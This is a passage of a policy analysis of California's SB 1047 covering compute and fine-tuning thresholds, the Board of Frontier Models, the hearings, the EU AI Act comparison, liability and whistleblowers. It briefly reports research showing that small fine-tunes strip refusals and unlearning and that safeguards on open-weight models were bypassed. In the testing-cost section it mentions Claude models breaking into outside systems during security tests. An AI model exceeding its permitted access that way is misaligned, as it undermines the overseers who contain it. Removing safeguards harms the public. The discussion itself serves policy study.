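Staff warned that the leaked specifications might not be entirely reliable but thought they were "in the right ballpark". The argument would hold even if GPT-4 had trained on only a tenth as many tokens, because the ratio would still be one part in 6.5 million.

Fine-tuning a given model takes about as much computing per token as the original training, so the ratio also applies roughly to operations. Dividing 10^26 operations by 65 million gives about 1.5 × 10^18. The committee's threshold was about 20 million times higher. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, enough fine-tuning to change a model's behaviour would cost about $1.50 in computing, and reaching the threshold would cost $30 million.

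Training on 100 samples can change a model's behaviour but cannot teach it much biology. However, a model may already contain dangerous information that it refuses to provide. Removing that refusal takes far less training than teaching the model the information.

Later research supports the staff's concern. Some developers use *unlearning*, techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model or make it hard to restore. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effect. It also describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code, so a developer can't assume that fine-tuning a model for one task will affect only that task. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*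 reports that researchers tested 21 popular models with published weights and bypassed the safeguards of every one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that practical defences can only increase the effort required.

During the original training, developers can make a model harder to fine-tune for harmful uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which researchers removed text about biological hazards from the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the missing abilities through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Only the original developer can take this precaution, which is a good reason to leave it some responsibility for derivatives. But even if an attacker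 needed ten times as much fine-tuning as in the staff's example, that would still be only about one two-millionth of the committee's threshold.

Staff proposed letting the Division change the threshold as evidence accumulated. That would not have solved the problem, because any threshold low enough to cover a harmful modification would also turn a hobbyist spending a few dollars into a developer who had to write a safety protocol. A threshold high enough to exempt hobbyists would leave the original developer responsible for nearly everything people did to its model.

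The European Commission set a high threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as a provider with its own duties. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication that a modifier has become a provider. In California, Wiener amended the bill in August 2024 to protect small modifiers. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes a permanent rule that nobody would become a developer by spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning, and says that no agency could change that figure.

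### A board, a movable threshold and auditors

The amendments let the Division change the computing thresholds and accredit the auditors that developers would have to hire. Staff wanted more supervision of the Division because these powers would let it influence who had to comply and how strictly. They moved the Division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a new Board of Frontier Models.

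The board would have five members from January 2026. The Governor would appoint one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia, all subject to Senate confirmation. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each choose one of the other two. Staff hoped this mix would keep the Division's work "fair and free of bias". But the text reserved no seat for a safety specialist or a representative of the public, who could have joined only through the academic seat or a legislative appointment.

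The Division would have to issue regulations by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, setting the thresholds for new models and fine-tuning. If it missed the first deadline, the old thresholds would continue to apply. It would have to take account of technical developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and target the models that posed the greatest risk. It could not change the $100 million minimum for new models, which would rise with inflation unless the Legislature acted.

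Staff gave two reasons for a movable threshold. Models of 10^26 operations might prove harmless, or better data and designs might make a model of 10^25 operations dangerous. The Division could have raised the threshold to exempt harmless models, but the minimum cost would probably have prevented it from covering smaller, dangerous ones by lowering the threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, a model of 10^25 operations costs $10 million and stays outside the bill wherever the Division sets the threshold. Falling prices would make this worse. Staff acknowledged part of the problem, writing that the Legislature might have to change the cost figure if dangerous models became cheaper.

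The minimum applied differently to fine-tuning. Anyone who added enough training to a covered model became a developer, regardless of what that training cost, and from 2027 the Division could have lowered the training threshold with no fixed limit. Under the June text, start-ups that built on other companies' models therefore had less certainty than those that trained their own, at least until Wiener's August amendment.

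The audit requirement was stricter than anything in the earlier texts, which had made accreditation optional. From January 1, 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before it could use a covered model or derivative, or make one available. The auditing profession barely existed, but three and a half years seemed a reasonable time to create it. The requirement gave the Future of Life Institute much of what it had requested in the spring.

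Staff drafted another clause less carefully. It required developers to audit their safety protocols, "including through third-party auditors". Staff deleted the words "as appropriate" from it but did not include a 2028 start date, so it could have required outside audits as soon as the act took effect. The text printed on July 3, which LegiScan reproduces, removed the clause. It also replaced the certificate before release with an annual independent audit, still from 2028, and no longer required the state to accredit the auditors.

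### The staff's verdict and the faults they admitted

Staff bluntly rejected critics' objections, writing that "SB 1047's requirements are not onerous" and calling the duties "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. They argued that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million to train, that it required risk assessments similar to those developers said they already did, and that developers needed to be able to shut down only what they controlled. They also denied that it would create a licensing regime or impose exorbitant costs on start-ups.

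The verdict is plausible for the companies the bill mainly targeted. Staff did not estimate the cost of compliance, but even $5 million would be only 5 percent of the cost of the cheapest covered training run. Their claim about cost was still too simple, because a company could also become a developer by spending about $30 million on fine-tuning. Their claim that the bill did not create a licensing regime was accurate until 2028. After that, a company would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before every release. This is not quite a government licence, but waiting for the certificate would have felt similar to a company.

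Staff called the exception they had written for public information "imperfect" because it gave advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields them from liability for what their users post. Staff also noticed that information might be on the internet only because another advanced model had produced it. The July 3 text fixed this second problem by requiring that the information be available "from sources other than a covered model".

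Wiener agreed to keep working on that exception, the board's structure and the bill's terminology. He also promised to move CalCompute into the state's university system and to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on enforcement and whistleblowers.

Staff set out to remove the term "hazardous capability" and deleted its definition, but one clause still required a developer's protocol to address modifications that might "generate hazardous capabilities". The phrase was still in the bill on July 3.

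## The Assembly Privacy Committee hearing of June 18

SB 1047 was fourth on the Assembly Privacy Committee's agenda for the afternoon of June 18, but the committee heard it first because Wiener was the first senator to arrive. The chair was Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat and former regulatory lawyer whose own bill on algorithmic discrimination Wiener had mentioned in April. As in the Senate, she allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), records a much fuller discussion than the Senate had held since the Judiciary Committee hearing, with questions from four members.

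Eleven days before the hearing, Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024) described a growing campaign against the bill by AI entrepreneurs. Wiener spent much of his opening answering them. He accepted the committee's amendments, stressed that the $100 million minimum was staying, and complained of online "scare tactics" about tiny start-ups.

### The supporters and the promises made in Seoul

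Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, who had also testified in April, spoke first and kept closer to the bill this time. She said that trust in the largest AI companies was crumbling and that history gave no reason to let an industry regulate itself when safety cut into its profits. The committee's staff had opened their analysis with a similar argument, quoting an open letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

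Ari Kagan, who represented Economic Security California Action, had founded a start-up that used AI to build donation software for nonprofits. He told the committee that the bill dealt with an extremely narrow set of risks, such as an attack that wiped out California's electric grid or the release of another pandemic. He said that current models did not pose these risks but the next generation might, and that he did not want to wait for an AI Chernobyl.

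Both Kagan and Wiener relied on promises that companies had made at a summit in Seoul four weeks earlier. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. This made the comparison with voluntary practice stronger than in April, when Senate staff relied on the White House commitments of 2023. A company that had promised to perform a safety evaluation could not easily call one impossible. But each company chose its own limits under the Seoul agreement, and nobody could fine it for exceeding them.

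Kagan gave a good reason for turning the promises into law. He said companies that keep voluntary commitments lose out because they fall behind in a race. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, later reflected this pressure by allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rule that binds every developer would reduce that pressure, at least among companies that want to sell in California.

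### Mathematics, weather and small firms

The first opposing witness was a scientist, unnamed in the transcript, from a small San Diego company that forecasts the weather in thousands of microclimates. Its customers included farmers, wineries and the Nature Conservancy, which used the forecasts to save water and plan controlled burns. He said some people called his work artificial intelligence, "but I call it math". He admitted that the bill would not cover his model.

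He objected that rules for the most powerful models would still affect firms like his. Small companies customise models built by larger ones, so they suffer if investment in the larger models dries up or if a model they depend on shuts down because somebody else misused it. He also thought his company might one day spend $100 million on training.

That last outcome was unlikely. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, one of the best AI weather models of the time, took about four weeks to train on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip can perform at most 2.75 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run used no more than about 2 × 10^22 operations. The bill's threshold was nearly 5,000 times higher. A forecasting company could spend a great deal on data and staff without approaching that threshold.

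He later told the committee that the bill limited the linear algebra taught in high school, a weaker argument than the one about small firms. Wiener agreed that it was linear algebra, but said developers were using it to build models that would change the world. The bill put duties on companies that trained very large and expensive models without restricting the mathematics, much as a law on chemical plants puts duties on factories without limiting chemistry. CalChamber made a more careful version of the objection, and it was a serious one. The bill determined whom to regulate by the size of the model, regardless of its purpose. A very large model that predicted only the weather would have had to go through the same process as one that could answer questions about viruses.

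Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents start-ups, made his case about small firms more fully in an August letter. It said that start-ups build their own models, adapt open-source ones or pay for access to other companies' models, and that they benefit from competition among developers in every case. Open-source models matter most because they spare a start-up the expensive part of the work. If liability made developers less willing to publish their weights, start-ups would lose access to models they could not easily replace.

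If safety testing added 5 percent to the cost of training a model and the developer passed all of it on, customers' prices would rise by less than 5 percent, because they also cover the computing that runs the model. A start-up could manage that increase, but it would have more trouble if a developer decided not to publish a model at all. That was a real possibility because the bill made developers consider what strangers might do with their weights. Engine weakened its letter, however, by objecting to a safety determination before training, a requirement that the Assembly committee had removed in June.

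Irwin asked the opponents what would happen if the bill did slow development. The scientist answered that a forecast that helped prevent a forest fire could also help an arsonist choose a dry day, and that he would be liable. Liability was very unlikely, even if his model had been large enough for the bill to apply. The list of critical harms ended with a vague category of "other grave harms", and a big wildfire can easily cost more than $500 million. But the amended text excluded harms from information that was otherwise publicly accessible, and the National Weather Service publishes warnings of dangerous fire weather for free.

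Ronak Daylami of CalChamber added that businesses would compare California with neighbouring states and develop their AI elsewhere. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring", because the law would apply to companies doing business in California wherever they trained their models. The US Supreme Court had allowed a state law with effects beyond its borders in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs raised in very tight confinement, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A developer that left California would therefore still have had to comply unless it also gave up its customers there.

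### CalChamber's remaining objections

Daylami said CalChamber was still reading the amendments. She appreciated that they had turned the bill into a more straightforward list of requirements, but thought they did very little to fix its fundamental problems. She still objected to "arbitrary" thresholds, liability for other people's misuse, severe penalties and the Frontier Model Division's new power to change which models the bill covered. She thought liability could not be separated from the other issues, because it would discourage companies from building large models. Bauer-Kahan left liability to the Judiciary Committee, where she also sat.

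Her most specific complaint was that the full shutdown requirement had no limiting principle, so a developer might have to shut down harmless products built on a model. The bill's text partly supports her. A developer had to be able to stop every derivative it controlled, and derivatives included a copy of a model combined with other software. If a developer ran a customer service assistant on a covered model, it had to be able to shut down the assistant too. But the bill required only the ability to carry out a shutdown, and left the developer to describe in its own protocol when it would do so. A court could order a full shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Daylami had identified a real burden in designing the system, but an unwanted shutdown of harmless products was a smaller risk than she suggested.

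### Whether to wait for harm

Irwin, who had worked on cybersecurity, said members had been hearing about the bill for six months. She began with the opponents' claim that the bill was premature because nobody yet knew the risks, and asked what harm there would be in waiting.

Wiener answered that, historically, the technology industry has asked legislators to do nothing until the harms are clear, and legislators, uncomfortable with the subject, have agreed. He blamed this habit for the "complete disaster" of data privacy and for the problems of social media. He accepted that acting too early could damage innovation, and presented the bill as a light-touch measure that avoided both mistakes.

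The comparison is useful but imperfect. Privacy violations and social media harmed many people gradually, so a late law could still do some good. A late law would do much less good in a pandemic, which makes Wiener's case stronger than his examples did. On the other hand, by the time legislators turned to privacy, they could study actual abuses and write rules against them. For AI in June 2024, they had forecasts and some early tests. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 calls this the "evidence dilemma," in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

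A rough calculation shows why people who take the risk of a pandemic seriously find the bill obviously worthwhile, while people who consider it science fiction do not. Suppose that ten covered models a year each cost $5 million to test, or $50 million in total. If the worst likely outcome is a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage, testing pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by ten percentage points, which is a large reduction. If the worst likely outcome is a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, testing needs to lower the yearly chance by only one in 20,000. The calculation leaves out the value of the lives lost and any cost from slower innovation.

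Evidence can also improve before a disaster happens, through tests, controlled trials and smaller incidents, and by 2026 it had. Wiener and Kagan both spoke as if waiting for evidence meant waiting for a disaster. In 2024, however, much of this evidence depended on tests that companies chose to run and publish. A law requiring tests would have been a way to find out whether stricter rules were necessary, and Wiener might have persuaded more sceptics if he had defended the bill on those grounds.

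### Who would work for the state

Irwin liked the idea of the Frontier Model Division but, like Min in April, doubted that the state could staff it. She knew from her work on cybersecurity how hard it was to hire people with that kind of expertise.

Wiener said the state had to be willing to pay the necessary salaries. He also pointed out that the committee's amendments had reduced the weight of the Division's guidance by requiring developers only to consider it, not to follow it. Bad guidance would therefore do less harm, but the Division's job was no easier, because the same amendments made it responsible for setting the computing thresholds and accrediting auditors. Irwin suggested shortening the Division's list of functions and relying more on NIST's standards, and Wiener said he was open to further changes.

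The British government had set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and had recruited senior researchers who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This showed that a government could attract experts, at least when it offered them substantial money, access to leading models and research they wanted to do. The Division would have relied on fees and spent much of its time reviewing certificates, so it would probably have found recruiting harder.

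### How long testing takes and what it costs

Irwin then asked what testing for catastrophic risks involved and how long it took. Wiener called on Chris Painter of METR, whom nobody had questioned in April. Painter said that METR took no position on legislation.

His impression was that the tests took "single-digit weeks" for the models then available. They cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to a few million, depending on the company and its methods, many of which were still new. He said this was "conservatively" a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run.

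The arithmetic supports him. Tests costing $200,000 would equal 0.2 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, and tests costing $9 million, the top of the "single-digit millions" range, would equal 9 percent. The share would be lower for more expensive models and higher for a company that became a developer by fine-tuning someone else's model, which could happen under the committee's text with about $30 million of computing.

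| Cost of tests | Share of a $30 million fine-tuning run | Share of a $100 million run | Share of a $500 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| $1 million | 3.3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| $5 million | 16.7% | 5% | 1% |
| $9 million | 30% | 9% | 1.8% |

The cost of testing therefore gave the largest laboratories no reason to oppose the bill. It could have been a considerable expense for a developer that did extensive fine-tuning, though nobody raised this at the hearing.

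Painter was estimating only how long it took to get early evidence that a model lacked a hazardous capability. Testers can stop fairly soon if a model does badly on every relevant task, but if it does well, they also have to find out how much it would actually help an attacker and whether its safeguards hold. His figures also left out the other costs of complying, such as securing the weights, building a shutdown capability, writing the protocol and, from 2028, paying for audits.

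Later evidence is mostly consistent with his estimate of single-digit weeks, at least as a description of what companies do. METR had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025. The European Union's code of practice for large models, published that July, gives 20 working days, or four weeks, as an example of enough time to evaluate most of the risks it covers.

It is less clear whether a few weeks is long enough. METR described its work on o3 as relatively quick and expected that more effort would have produced better performance. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Commercial pressure may therefore explain short tests just as well as scientific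 need does.

The best experiments take longer still. The randomised trial of AI help for 153 novices in a biology laboratory ran in the summer of 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. A developer that waited for such a study before each release would be selling an outdated model, so in practice it would have to rely on weaker evidence, perhaps a trial of an earlier model.

Developers rarely publish what their dangerous-capability tests cost, so Painter's cost estimate is harder to check. Standard tests can be cheap to run. For their Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025, researchers led by Princeton ran nine models through nine benchmarks in areas such as coding and web navigation for about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 a model. Most of the cost in Painter's range presumably came from people: specialists who write the tasks, experts who try to get past the safeguards, and volunteers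 whose results provide a comparison. Testers now also have to isolate their experiments better, as Anthropic learned when its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Painter's estimate still seems reasonable for a first screening of a model that turns out to be harmless, but it is probably too low for the leading models of 2026, some of which their developers treat as dangerous enough to need special safeguards.

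### Hoover's question and what Wiener had turned down

Josh Hoover, a Republican, asked the opponents what a better balance would look like. Only the scientist answered. He said the state should apply its existing laws on cybersecurity, fraud and impersonation to people who misused AI, and leave the core science alone.

Relying on existing law works well for fraud, where the police can often find the offender and a court can order compensation. It works much less well for the harms the bill covers. Someone who releases a pathogen may be dead, abroad or impossible to identify, and no offender could pay for the damage. Existing law can threaten that person with punishment, but it cannot make a developer check beforehand whether its model would help them. Critics who think the bill's duties are badly designed still need another way to prevent these harms, and neither witness offered one.

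Hoover then asked Wiener why he had chosen his approach. Wiener listed what people had urged him to include and he had rejected:

- a government licence to build or release a model
- strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm from its model even if it had acted reasonably
- a private right of action, which would have let people other than the Attorney General sue under the act

Wiener gave the same list to the committee's Republican vice-chair, Joe Patterson, a few minutes later. It shows that he had disappointed some of his allies, and that several comments at the hearing were based on a harsher bill than the one before the committee. The bill could still be demanding, though, even if it was milder than the alternatives. When Wiener repeatedly called it "light-touch", Patterson replied that "nobody else has described it to me quite that way". Even Bauer-Kahan, who supported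 the bill, preferred the word "reasonable".

Wiener also understated the bill's reach when he told Irwin that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had skipped its evaluation. The amended text allowed some remedies for an imminent threat, and it prohibited releasing an unreasonably dangerous model even after a careful evaluation.

### A major rewrite at short notice

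Patterson's main concern was that he had not had time to hear from everyone the rewritten bill would affect, including its supporters. The day before the hearing, he had seen people gathered outside his office trying to work out what the amendments did. He praised the staff's analysis and said that something needed to happen on AI safety.

The complaint was fair, because staff had replaced the bill's central mechanism and several of its main definitions, and even Daylami, a former chief consultant to the committee, could not yet say what the changes meant. Bauer-Kahan apologised for the timeline. She said her staff had been sending emails late into the night and had prioritised writing a bill that people could understand and follow.

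No rule prevented the Privacy Committee from voting before the new text was in print. The California Constitution requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before a house's final vote, but not before a committee vote. The Legislature printed the new text on June 20, and the Judiciary Committee did not hear the bill until July 2. This limited the damage by giving opponents twelve days to prepare for the second hearing, which was tight but workable.

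CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) later called the bill "a moving target" whose constant changes made it difficult to analyse. That was true, but CalChamber had contributed to the changes, since staff had quoted its catch-22 argument as a reason for removing the limited duty exemption. Wiener told Patterson that he had tried to avoid this problem by publishing an outline as a separate bill in September 2023, but had received little feedback until the spring.

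### The comparison with the EU AI Act

Bauer-Kahan spoke last. She said nobody had told her directly that they disputed the bill's definition of critical harm, and that many companies represented by CalChamber already assessed their risks. The same companies, she said, would have to go "significantly further" to comply with the EU AI Act, which she said everyone believed would require licensing for models this risky. She asked why it was then unreasonable for California to ask for risk assessments.

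Daylami answered that CalChamber had not had time to compare the amended bill with the Act. People had told her that SB 1047 went further in some respects, though she could not vouch for it. Bauer-Kahan accepted this and asked to hear later where the two were inconsistent. Wiener said his bill did not go nearly as far as the EU.

The Act's text was already final. EU governments had approved it on May 21, the day the Senate passed SB 1047. Its rules for *general-purpose models*, those that can perform a wide range of tasks, come in two layers. Every provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data, and must generally keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model. (Open-source models are exempt from some of this.) A provider whose model poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes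 above 10^25 operations, must also:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the European level
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. It does not need approval before training or release. Bauer-Kahan was therefore wrong about licensing, which was her main example of Europe going further than California.

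| | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | SB 1047 as amended in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $100 million |
| Risks | Broad, including fundamental rights | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage or comparable harm |
| Licence before release | No | No |
| Explicit duty to build a shutdown capability | No | Yes |
| Certificate under penalty of perjury | No | Yes |
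| Outside audits | Not required by the Act itself | Required from 2028 |
| Copyright and training-data duties | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10 percent of the model's development cost, then 30 percent |

Europe covered more models and a wider range of risks, and set larger fines. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $307 billion in 2023, so its maximum fine in Europe would have been about $9.2 billion, compared with $10 million in California for a first violation with a $100 million model. California went further in specifying what developers had to do before training and in requiring audits and personal certification of compliance by officers. It also banned more directly the release of a model with an unreasonable risk, though the European Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. What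 people had told Daylami was correct, and Wiener's claim about the EU was too broad.

Still, Bauer-Kahan's basic point is right about testing, because a company that evaluates its models for Europe has already done much of the work that California wanted. The European duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet the duties, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to use outside evaluators in many cases, which brings the code closer to SB 1047 than the AI Act's own wording is.

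A company might also have reasons to accept the European rules and oppose California's. It can keep a product out of Europe more easily than it can withdraw from the state where it has its headquarters. Meta withheld its new multimodal models from Europe in July 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. An executive may also care more about signing under penalty of perjury than about a fine the company would pay. Daylami mentioned neither reason. She said she was worried about differing standards and repeated the industry coalition's request that California wait for the results of federal work on AI.

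Bauer-Kahan asked what in that work was enforceable. Daylami had no example, and Wiener said nothing was. President Biden's executive order did impose binding reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, but it set no binding standard for testing or safeguards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The vote

The bill received five ayes on the first roll call, one short of the majority it needed, and Bauer-Kahan left the roll open for absent members. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) gives the final result as 8–0. All eight Democrats voted aye, and the three Republicans, Patterson, Hoover and Diane Dixon, did not vote.

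Patterson had said he was not committing to oppose the bill, Hoover had agreed that AI carried risks, and Dixon had not spoken on it. All three voted no on a gift certificate bill that day, so they were willing to vote against a bill. They also withheld their votes on the other AI bill before the committee, Becker's SB 942, which had passed the Senate in the spring.

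## Assembly Judiciary on liability, enforcement and whistleblowers

Wiener believed that most of the opposition to SB 1047 came from fear of lawsuits. On June 18 he told Joe Patterson that this fear was misplaced, because the bill's liability was "dramatically narrower" than what developers already faced. He said only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, and only if a catastrophe had happened and the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. According to CalMatters' transcript, Patterson then asked whether the bill stopped other lawsuits, and Wiener said it did not.

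The Assembly Judiciary Committee heard the bill on July 2. Most of the text fell outside the committee's jurisdiction, so its staff concentrated on civil penalties, whistleblowers and the model jury instructions. Their analysis of these subjects was sounder than their account of the technology. In the analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, they attributed both the 2017 WannaCry ransomware and the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline partly to AI. There is no good evidence for either claim. WannaCry spread through a flaw in Windows, and the pipeline's attackers got in with a stolen password. WannaCry caused billions of dollars of damage, which shows that a cyberattack can easily exceed the bill's $500 million threshold, but the attackers did not use a frontier model.

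### What developers already risked

Most lawsuits against an AI developer would probably be for *negligence*, which means failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Suppose a company releases a model without testing whether it will help someone attack a hospital's computers, and an attacker then uses it for that. The hospital could argue that a careful company would have run the test and fixed the problem. The company might answer that nobody else ran such a test, that the attacker would have succeeded without the model, or that the attacker alone was to blame. A court may accept the last defence, but is less likely to if the company should have foreseen this kind of crime.

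Under *strict liability*, the hospital would not have to prove that the company was careless. California courts have applied this rule to defective products since 1963, so a carmaker pays for injuries caused by a faulty brake even if its inspections were excellent. The injured person still has to prove a defect. In 2024, the courts had not settled whether an AI model was a product for this purpose, or what would count as a defect in one.

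Wiener was right that people could already sue developers over models of any size and losses of any amount, though he admitted that the law was "probably a little unsettled". Committee staff agreed with his main point, writing that existing law seemed flexible enough for people harmed by AI to recover damages from a developer that had injured them negligently, recklessly or intentionally, "at least in theory".

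But this only partly addresses a developer's worry. The bill added a new kind of lawsuit without removing any existing ones, so the developer's total exposure would have grown, even if only slightly.

The bill could also have made ordinary negligence lawsuits easier to win. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this presumption. After a disaster, victims could have pointed to a test that SB 1047 required and the developer had not done. The presumption would have fit cases of smaller harm less well, because the Legislature wrote the safety duties to prevent catastrophes. A lawyer could still have cited those duties as evidence of what a careful company does.

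Some supporters wanted this effect. Sneha Revanur had told the Privacy Committee on June 18 that the bill would "clarify the duty of care for developers" by building on tort law. The jury instructions would have had a similar effect, because the Frontier Model Division was supposed to draft them so that jurors would compare a developer's safety protocol with those of similar companies. Judiciary staff thought the bill's list of factors might be too specific and technical. Wiener's amendments loosened the list but kept that comparison.

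A careful developer could have benefited too, by showing a jury that it had done everything the state asked, but it could still have faced private lawsuits. Although Wiener told Hoover in June that a developer that had done its evaluation was "protected", the bill stated that its duties added to those under other laws and did not limit anyone's existing rights. A hospital that sued could still have argued that reasonable care required more than the bill did.

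### What the Attorney General could sue over

The text in print on July 2 let the Attorney General sue after finding that someone was violating the act. This provision no longer used the phrase "reasonable cause," which Umberg had questioned in April. Staff found several remedies unclear, and Wiener agreed to replace the whole enforcement section.

The new section made it unlawful for a developer to fail to meet its safety duties or to violate the pricing rules or whistleblower provisions, and for a company running a computing cluster to fail to check its customers or publish its prices. The table shows the remedies the state could seek in court.

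| Remedy | Condition in the amended text |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computing, and 30 percent for later violations | Any violation from January 1, 2026 |
| Order to modify, shut down or delete a model | The model has caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or is an imminent threat to public safety |
| Monetary damages | None stated |
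| Punitive damages | Clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud |
| Attorney's fees and costs | None stated |

None of these remedies required a catastrophe. A developer that tested its model perfectly but failed to submit its annual certificate could have owed a penalty. After a violation, a court could have ordered a company to delete a model that had damaged property, and the bill set no minimum amount of damage. The $500 million figure helped define the harms that developers had to guard against, but it was never a condition for going to court.

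The Attorney General could still have sued a developer that evaluated its model, found an unreasonable risk and released the model anyway. This is the clearest case for a lawsuit, and Wiener's summary left it out.

Even Wiener's claim that only the Attorney General could sue was no longer quite true after the amendments he accepted on July 2. The new section let the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, sue over whistleblower violations that also broke the Labor Code. Employees harmed by such a violation could ask a court for a temporary order themselves. Neither exception concerned what a model did, so his claim still held for the lawsuits that worried developers most.

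Perhaps the fairest reading is that Wiener was predicting how the Attorney General would behave, since an office with few lawyers to spare would be unlikely to assign them to a case over a late certificate. But he presented this as the bill's meaning, and a company's lawyers would have based their advice on the text.

### How much a violation could cost

Staff wrote that a lay person might not know how much money the penalty percentages represented, and that the amount would "presumably" be substantial. They then quoted Wiener's explanation of how a model's performance rises with computing, which contains no dollar figure. For a developer that trained the cheapest covered model from scratch, the penalty limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

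The bill measured the cost at average cloud prices at the time of training. A company that used its own chips could not have reduced the penalty by showing that it had paid less.

The formula was harder to apply to other companies. If a cluster operator failed to record a customer's identity and the customer never trained anything, there was no covered model on whose cost a court could base the penalty. A company could also become a developer by spending $30 million to fine-tune a model that had cost $100 million to train. Its maximum first penalty would be $3 million if only the fine-tuning counted, or $13 million if the original training did too. Staff did not discuss either case.

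The monetary damages raised a similar question because the replacement did not specify whose losses the state could recover. It dropped the printed text's mention of damages "to persons" whom a violation had harmed. Those losses could have been the state's own, such as the cost of responding to an emergency. If they included the public's losses, the damages might have been far larger than any penalty.

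Staff had found the printed version's treatment of punitive damages "somewhat confusing", and the amendments limited these damages more clearly by tying them to an existing section of the Civil Code. Under that section, malice includes despicable conduct that consciously disregards other people's safety. Forgetting a test would not meet that definition, but hiding a frightening result to release a model on time might.

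Staff also objected that the bill told courts to disregard *corporate formalities*, the legal separation between affiliated companies, without providing a standard for doing so. Without such a rule, a large company could put its model into a subsidiary with $1 million in the bank, and if the subsidiary then owed a $10 million penalty, the state could collect only a tenth of it. The replacement text made the parent liable as well if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and that structure would frustrate recovery. It still did not say how strong the proof had to be. The court case that staff quoted to illustrate such a standard was about punitive damages, so it offered little guidance. The new section also voided any contract that tried to pass a developer's liability under the act on to its customers.

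SB 53's enforcement provisions were much more modest. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that Newsom convened a working group after his veto to design a framework for frontier models. A 2025 analysis from the California Legislature described a draft that still left the civil penalty amount blank. The final act capped it at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The large developers it applies to have annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty costs them less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

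SB 53 also penalizes different violations. A large developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish its safety framework, making false statements about its risks, failing to report a serious incident, or not following its own framework. The act does not provide for deletion orders, and it does not prohibit releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, as SB 1047 would have. A company that publishes a weak framework and follows it therefore faces less legal risk under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047.

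### The right to warn

In the open letter that Privacy Committee staff had quoted, published on June 4, 2024, AI company employees also wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

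This was a fair description of California law. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects public and private employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. It did not cover an engineer whose only concern was that a legal model might help someone build a weapon.

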